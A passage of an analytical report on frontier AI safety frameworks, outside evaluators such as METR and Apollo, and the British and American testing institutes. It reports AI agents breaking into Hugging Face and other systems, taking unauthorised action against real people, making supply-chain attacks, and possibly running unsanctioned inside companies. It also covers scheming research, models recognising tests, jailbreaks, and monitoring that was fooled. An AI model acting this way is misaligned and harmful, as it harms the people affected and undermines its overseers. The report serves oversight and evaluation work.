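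OpenAI nevertheless led the July 2026 index in risk assessment, because reviewers thought it had a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers than its competitors. Its methods had survived two changes of leadership and, if the Financial Times was right, much shorter deadlines. The index closed before the August reorganisation and Robinson's departure, so it cannot show whether the methods will survive those changes too.

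The decline is clearest in uplift trials, and not only at OpenAI. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial in a system card since GPT-5. For Google DeepMind, the institute found only an earlier laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, run by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories.

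Companies did something similar after the 33/50 pollution programme, keeping some practices and giving up others. But a company that has already added safeguards to a model as a precaution has less reason to run a trial, and a newer model may be out before the trial ends.

### The tests that changed Anthropic's safeguards

The best-documented case of test results changing a company's decision is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had released earlier models with AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending them against opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, required much stronger protections against misuse and against theft by sophisticated criminals and other attackers not backed by a state.

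A model needed ASL-3 protections if it reached Anthropic's novice threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold. An inconclusive test was therefore a reason for stronger protection.

Anthropic concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for stronger protections that it could use ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks that stood in for parts of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected a model to come close to the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to use the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if Anthropic had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to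 start finding their faults.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not say that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

TIME magazine made a stronger claim. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical article from the same day, TIME reported that Anthropic had activated the protections after testers found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic itself said it did not yet know whether Opus 4 needed them.

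The most visible new protection was a set of classifiers. Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited, permitted and borderline, generated artificial examples of each, and trained language models to recognise them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic paid researchers to look for ways around them, using Sonnet 3.7 as the test model. They found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses these revealed.

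Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights. It acknowledged that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The test results for Opus 4 may have had little effect on Anthropic's decision, because the company had already planned to use ASL-3 protections. The results for Sonnet 3.7 had more influence, since they helped persuade the company to prepare. The policy also mattered because it set out in advance what Anthropic had to do if it was unsure. Without that rule, a company eager to launch could have used the same uncertainty to justify selling the model with its old protections while waiting for better evidence.

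Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same date as Opus 4 and under the same policy. Sonnet 4 showed only modest improvements on the same tests, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. A general increase in caution at the company therefore cannot explain why Opus 4 got stronger protections. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had planned from the start to give its most advanced model those protections.

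Anthropic might have built some of these protections without a policy. But Karnofsky says the Responsible Scaling Policy made better classifiers a priority, and the sequence of events fits his account. The protections have also lasted. Anthropic had reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but a year later it decided that Opus 4.7 needed protections at least as strong.

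Anthropic later wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The classifiers used some extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic still released its best model, so the case is poor evidence that a test can make a company give up a product, though it is good evidence that a test can make a company add safeguards.

### When the finding is more serious

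OpenAI faced a more serious finding in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level either by exploiting unknown flaws on its own or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

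OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger restrictions. These included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and closer monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI changed the conditions of the release because Astra received the highest rating in its framework, but it still sold the model.

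Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview and did not offer it to the general public. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic released its successor in two forms that share the same underlying model. Fable 5, which is available to everyone, blocks risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic also experimented with training Opus 4.7 to be worse at cyber tasks.

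This is probably the closest any of these companies has come to letting a dangerous finding stop a general release. It is also awkward evidence for the frameworks, because Anthropic restricted access largely over a cyber danger that its framework did not formally cover, so no threshold required it to act. Its testers had the skill to find the problem and enough influence for the finding to matter. Years of working under the framework may have given them that influence, but concern about the damage or the company's reputation could also explain it.

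### What happens when outsiders find the problem

All these decisions relied mainly on the companies' own assessments. Outsiders also publish many findings about frontier models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined what companies did about those findings.

They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down in two steps:

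- They classed 211 findings as adverse. Each had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and to describe a possible safety hazard according to developers' own published frameworks.
- Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86.0%).

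The frameworks made part of this study possible by giving the researchers the companies' own descriptions of what would be dangerous. But the main result is about public accountability, and it cannot show how often companies acted. Suppose a government institute publishes a jailbreak in June. In July the company blocks it, along with ten others its own staff had found, and announces only that the model is now harder to misuse. Under the study's definition, the company has not responded, even though it fixed the problem.

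A company might stay silent about a fix for good reasons. Describing exactly what it changed could help attackers look for a way around the new defence. It might already have been working on the problem, in which case crediting the outside report would be misleading. Some findings may concern a model the company was about to replace.

Confidentiality can also keep the public from seeing that a finding led to a fix. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Some government institutes prefer to keep their full findings private. If an evaluator reports a flaw confidentially and the company fixes it before launch, the flaw may never appear among the 449 reports, and such omissions would make companies look less responsive than they are.

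The 25 findings with an attributed response, about 14%, are therefore best read as a minimum for how often companies responded to the published findings, assuming the responses did what the companies said. In the other 154 cases, companies may have carefully fixed some problems and completely ignored others, but the public has no reliable way to tell which.

That is a serious weakness if outside testing is supposed to put pressure on companies. An evaluator who gets no response to a report cannot easily tell whether to repeat the test, warn a regulator or move on. The index also found that, although outsiders could test some models themselves, no company had disclosed an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model.

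Most of the adverse findings had no documented uptake in government policy either. The Belfer researchers found uptake for 40 of the 211, and binding action in only one case.

In the ASL-3 case, Anthropic had written down in advance what would follow a worrying or inconclusive result. Companies receive most outside findings without any rule about who must respond or by when. After comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the Belfer researchers recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

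## Independent evaluators: their money, staff and access

Independent evaluators differ in who pays them and in how much companies let them see. Their funding is a clue to whether they would survive without frameworks, and their access limits how much their tests can reveal.

### Who pays METR

METR relies mainly on donations. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a collaborative funding initiative helped raise about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and run evaluations that monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, roughly eleven times Apollo's start-up grant from the year before.

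A year later METR asked donors for more, saying in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. If together they used $15 million a year, METR's share of the Canary money would last about 14 months. But the $15 million is based on an appeal for donations, so it reflects what METR hoped to spend.

METR's listed donors include foundations such as Pew and Packard, people from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, but it used to take limited donations from their employees, except senior decision-makers. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction.

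AI companies don't pay METR, but they give it free model access and free tokens, the units of text in which they bill for using a model. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A donor could pay for tokens for a public model, but only the developer can supply an unreleased one, so METR still depends on the companies.

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. METR has told donors that its research is limited mainly by how fast it can grow this team. Companies' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, and the people who can check those details could usually work at a frontier company. METR therefore has to use donated money to compete with those companies on pay.

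METR has had some success in hiring. In 2025 it hired a senior economist, Tom Cunningham, from OpenAI, and he is still on its staff list. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors' support for more hiring that spring, including researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. METR's staff looks stronger than it did when the first framework came out.

### Apollo puts evaluations second

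Apollo has moved further from its original plan of auditing the leading companies. It became known for testing whether models scheme, which means covertly working against their developers in pursuit of other goals. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that its research had shifted to the "science of scheming", with evaluations now its second priority. It argued that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo would rather find out how scheming arises as companies scale up training, and whether training models not to scheme will fail.

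This was a change of emphasis, and Apollo's staff continued to run evaluations. Apollo still called testing campaigns central to its research, because researchers have to observe many models to tell a general pattern from one model's quirk. It was also still recruiting people to run evaluations with frontier developers.

Apollo was growing as well. It had three people in a new San Francisco office, wanted more than ten there by the end of the year, and planned to open a Washington office in June. It had also built Watcher, a product that helps companies' security teams monitor AI coding agents and block their harmful actions. Watcher could give Apollo income that doesn't depend on frameworks or donors. It could also shift Apollo's work towards problems that businesses will pay to solve, such as agents that leak passwords, and away from dangers that no customer has faced yet.

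Apollo's change of direction fits the concern that capability tests soon become outdated. A framework requires each new model to be tested, but Apollo concluded that running more of these tests was no longer the best use of its researchers.

### Nonprofits, testing firms and a consultancy

The other independent evaluators range from small nonprofits to one of the world's largest consultancies. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Pattern Labs is a commercial tester. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo as outside groups that had tested the o3 model.

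The largest sums involve Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments use AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. That would be $200 million a year from each, almost twelve times METR's part of the Canary money. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards.

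The expected investment could shrink, and the announcement did not specify how much of the money would pay for tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If the money arrives, though, evaluation will have become a business with the developer as one of its main investors.

### Whose money would vanish if frameworks did?

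If the frameworks ended, METR would automatically lose very little of its funding. No company pays it to carry out a framework. In its largest published projects of 2026, METR studied whether developers could lose control of their own AI agents, which donors could care about without any framework. METR now describes its role in inventing frameworks as something it did "previously". It still listed advising companies on their policies as work for 2026, but only among what it called opportunistic projects.

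The European contract is a less direct case. It supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and GovAI counts the frameworks among the foundations of that law. But if every company dropped its framework, the Act would remain in force and European officials would still need the help.

Accenture's work depends on a promise that Anthropic's chief executive made in an essay, and Apollo sells its product to companies that want to control their coding agents, so both could continue without a safety framework.

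The answer might have been different in 2023 or 2024. Oliver Habryka remembered the case for frameworks being central to his conversations about grants to METR and Apollo, and it may have persuaded donors to give money that other arguments would not have attracted. Evaluators seem to have since found new reasons for people to fund them. This supports the claim that their capacity has lasted, at least in money and staff, but it also makes their present budgets poor evidence of what the frameworks originally caused.

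### Too few auditors or too little access?

In 2024 an Anthropic employee argued online that no organisation could carry out a full outside audit of the company's compliance with its policy. The employee also pointed out that Anthropic had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and was paying for new evaluators to get started.

A critic said that METR had complained of too little access. METR did describe its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it called for evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access.

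Beth Barnes, speaking for METR, then said it was short of people and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. It also did not want to scare off potential competitors or let the public believe that it officially oversaw the companies. But Barnes thought companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for work that needed little of METR's time. For example, a company could ask METR to comment on its testing plan or let a METR employee observe from inside the company. If METR then missed a test for lack of staff, Barnes expected both sides to want to tell the public that it was METR's fault.

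Later events mostly support Barnes's account of 2024. When companies gave METR access, it used that access within months, starting with the kind of work Barnes had described, including placing one employee inside Anthropic.

But staff may now be the tighter limit. Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October 2026 involved six METR employees. Four such arrangements would require 24 people, almost METR's entire technical staff, leaving few to develop new tests. Anthropic's employee was wrong to treat the shortage as a reason for doing little in 2024, but a company making the same complaint today would have a better case.

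### From the finished model to the training run

METR began by evaluating early versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI chose to share. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its model evaluations, with no entry between 17 March 2023 and 7 August 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their first frameworks in that period. METR was building tasks and hiring during those months, but the frameworks did not quickly lead to regular outside tests.

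Eleven entries followed in one year. Three were on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without their developers' involvement. The other eight were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, mostly on models shortly before or after their release.

OpenAI says it has given outsiders early checkpoints, copies of a model saved before it is finished, since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. It says these tests supplement the evaluations it runs under its Preparedness Framework, so its conclusions under the framework did not depend on them.

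Testing a nearly finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A company may use a model internally long before it releases it, and some of the worst outcomes could happen then. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- The danger depends on the company as well as the model. A tester who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors all its uses or how staff respond to an alarm.
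- Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was.

METR had started to overcome these limits before Apollo wrote this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work, so METR could check the reasoning against evidence the public did not have.

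In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission, but could not keep a large operation hidden from an active investigation. It said its broad access let it omit the caveats that earlier projects had needed. During the same project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

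Outside review also became part of how Anthropic revised its claims. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the company's February risk report. The second reflected changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, although the two versions do not prove that METR's criticism prompted every change.

As evaluators get more access, they need security staff as well as testers, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets can be attacked in place of the companies themselves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

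### The September pledges

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to providing this access regardless of what its competitors did. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

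Anthropic put its version into practice within weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. SecureBio and Accenture were also evaluating, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organizations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

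Anthropic soon used that right to heavily redact METR's first assessment under the arrangement, the November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

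Readers of that assessment know where the gaps are but have to rely on METR's account of what is in them. This matters more because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have read it differently.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms and calls all four organizations good choices, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

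| Evaluator | What it will examine | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed areas |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study of its monitoring is planned | One training run in the first phase, within which METR sets its own priorities |
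| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings to be made public |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for results that score well.)

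Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which, from early December, its staff can work at OpenAI's offices, question a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning. They can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce can appeal disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

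The appeal to the board committee may be the most valuable of these terms, because an unfavourable finding that OpenAI removes from the public report will still reach people who oversee its managers. The committee could ignore the finding, but it could not later claim to have been unaware of it.

### What Apollo can see and say

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the most ambitious of the four. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, computing power and conversations with its researchers. Apollo will publish two reports.

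OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could report this if the system's logs showed the gap. Without access to the logs, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

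The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees sometimes get things wrong and a company should not have to answer for every remark they make. But it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, hearing about problems that nobody wrote down.

By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at an organisation called Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

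A clean report can reveal very little if the evaluator's scope is narrow. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 50% chance that one of ten training stages rewards deception, and Apollo can examine one stage, chosen at random, with a perfect test. If it finds nothing, the company has a clean report from a respected evaluator, but the chance that the problem exists has fallen only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. If the company chose the stage itself, the report could be even less informative.

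Apollo's right to describe its limits therefore matters, because without it the public might have taken a pilot with six people inside OpenAI as proof of thorough oversight. OpenAI says the agreements carry out what it promised under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### How independent are they?

Some critics think that even full access would not be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally be considered to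 have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and METR works inside a company only by invitation. The point about closeness is easier to test, because METR's published findings can show whether friendship has made it lenient. In March 2026 METR reported that the researcher it had placed inside Anthropic had found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security systems. An evaluator anxious to please the company might have kept quiet about them, although the researcher was there to find weaknesses. Closeness could still affect METR in subtler ways, such as through shared assumptions about which dangers deserve attention.

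Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its plan to invest alongside Accenture will test how strictly it applies that standard.

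Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A shared standard makes it harder for a company to offer poor terms and then present the result as an ordinary independent evaluation, but it can't stop the company from choosing an evaluator that ignores the standard. In September, Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

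### Frameworks, incidents or public pressure?

No framework clause accounts for the agreements of autumn 2026. Anthropic's policy does not require embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's leaves outside testing to the company's judgement. Anthropic instead cited Amodei's essay and the White House accord as its reasons, and Altman was responding to Anthropic.

Events that summer had made the case for deeper access easier to understand. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. On 30 September, METR's president and Apollo's chief executive both testified to the US Senate about the behaviour of AI systems. A company that refused access to such evaluators would have had to justify the refusal to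 a much larger audience than in 2024.

But public pressure after July cannot explain the earlier steps. Anthropic had shared unredacted drafts in October 2025, and four companies had given METR access to their internal models by March 2026. In 2024, Barnes had suggested placing an evaluator inside a company, two years before Amodei pledged to do so.

The frameworks contributed to this access most clearly by giving evaluators something to examine. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's risk reports, which its policy now requires. Amodei likewise proposes that evaluators verify that companies are keeping their safety commitments, and they would have less to check if those commitments weren't published. Years of work on frameworks had probably also made METR a familiar partner for the companies, though it would have had a relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic anyway from testing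 GPT-4 and Claude.

Working relationships, some of them built around frameworks, most likely led companies to open up gradually to independent evaluators in 2025 and early 2026. The incidents and public alarm then probably led several companies to promise this openness at the same time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. Two months later, Apollo reported the first of these problems at OpenAI.

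## Government testing institutes and what their access rests on

Independent evaluators get inside access to a company only when the company allows it. Governments could compel access by law, but Britain and the United States have not done so for their testing institutes, which test unreleased models only with the developers' agreement.

### A large institute and a small one

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has far more money. It lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. In May 2024 it had little more than 30 researchers. Its employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and have got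 models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

UK AISI publishes a lot. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A month later, the institute published a study of protein models that anyone can download. The study found that removing dangerous data before training worked as a safeguard, but further training could undo it.

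During a routine cyber evaluation run by the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security, and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. A government laboratory that tests dangerous models evidently needs good containment as well as good testers, and a developer could reasonably ask about containment before sharing its next model.

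The American institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). METR hoped to spend more than that in 2026. A small budget can affect test results, because an agent often solves harder tasks when testers pay for more computing power. The British institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

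The American institute is also on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered the government in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Its recent public evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models. It also writes guidance for other testers. NIST, its parent agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on the institute's draft on evaluating uplift.

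### Testing Kimi K3

In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A joint test from July 2026 was unusual because it fell between a pre-release and a post-release test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody would be able to withdraw the model. The institutes released their results on 23 July, when people could already use the model but could not yet download it.

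*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

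"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | The most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
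| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated in the summary | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models the institutes had tested earlier did so six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45% for Kimi K3, and from about 35% to 93% for a model that succeeded seven times. The difference in full code execution is more convincing.

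Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. They also noted that their simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that its designers had deliberately included.

The test also shows how cooperation from developers helps the institutes evaluate models. The institutes ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. An outsider can't normally do this without the developer's help. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on it, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

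### From a summit pledge to signed agreements

The British institute's access began with the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The agreement set no penalty for a company that didn't. In February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun such tests, but in April Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let it test their newest models before release. Both reports could be true, since testing could begin with one company. Three of the developers that Politico said had not given access already had a framework or were about to publish one, so neither a framework nor a summit pledge had guaranteed access.

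The American institute got firmer access in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to share major new models with it before and after release. The first joint tests followed within months. By then, Britain and the United States had also agreed to test models together and share access to them.

These agreements survived the change of president in 2025, but the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reports that the government renegotiated them to fit the new administration's directives. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

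Frameworks alone don't explain when companies granted access. Google DeepMind had published its framework two years before it signed with the American institute. xAI signed the same day as Google DeepMind, though its framework was only weakly linked to its release decisions. The obvious change in spring 2026 was in the models. Anthropic had just withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and officials wanted to understand such models before release. Sources at AI companies also told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

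An executive order followed on 2 June. It set up a voluntary process that may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). This would be longer than any outside evaluator had with GPT-5.5. But the order gave much of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to build a classified test of cyber ability and decide how capable a model must be for the process to cover it.

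US officials finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House did not immediately explain how it would measure or report the results. The White House still had not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer has agreed to or whether it has kept the agreement.

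Britain relies on similar arrangements. Its institute, UK AISI, describes its safeguards work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Such arrangements can give it very early access to models. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and then received a newer checkpoint, which it reported was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. ARC's test of GPT-4 had covered only early versions, but UK AISI was able to publish how a later version's results differed.

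British access is also vulnerable because most of the leading developers are American. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The British institute has evidently had access to Mythos 5, because the model was involved in its testing incident. But the order shows that the US government could end such testing even if the developer wanted it to continue.

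### Tests that need nobody's permission

The American institute's work on Chinese models shows what a government will test when no framework or agreement is involved.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, on rented cloud chips with the developer's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It found that the best Chinese models were roughly eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI had earlier evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found only a modest improvement over an older DeepSeek model.

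The institute runs these tests because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, according to NIST. The plan also asks for assessments of foreign influence and of how the United States compares with its competitors. The reports therefore compare Chinese models with American ones and don't use developers' capability thresholds.

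So a government can build a testing team and give it regular work without any help from frameworks. But testing published weights is not a full substitute for access to a closed model:

| | The developer cooperates | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| When testing can start | Before release | Usually after the weights are out |
| Safeguards | The developer can switch them off | Testers can try to remove them with further training |
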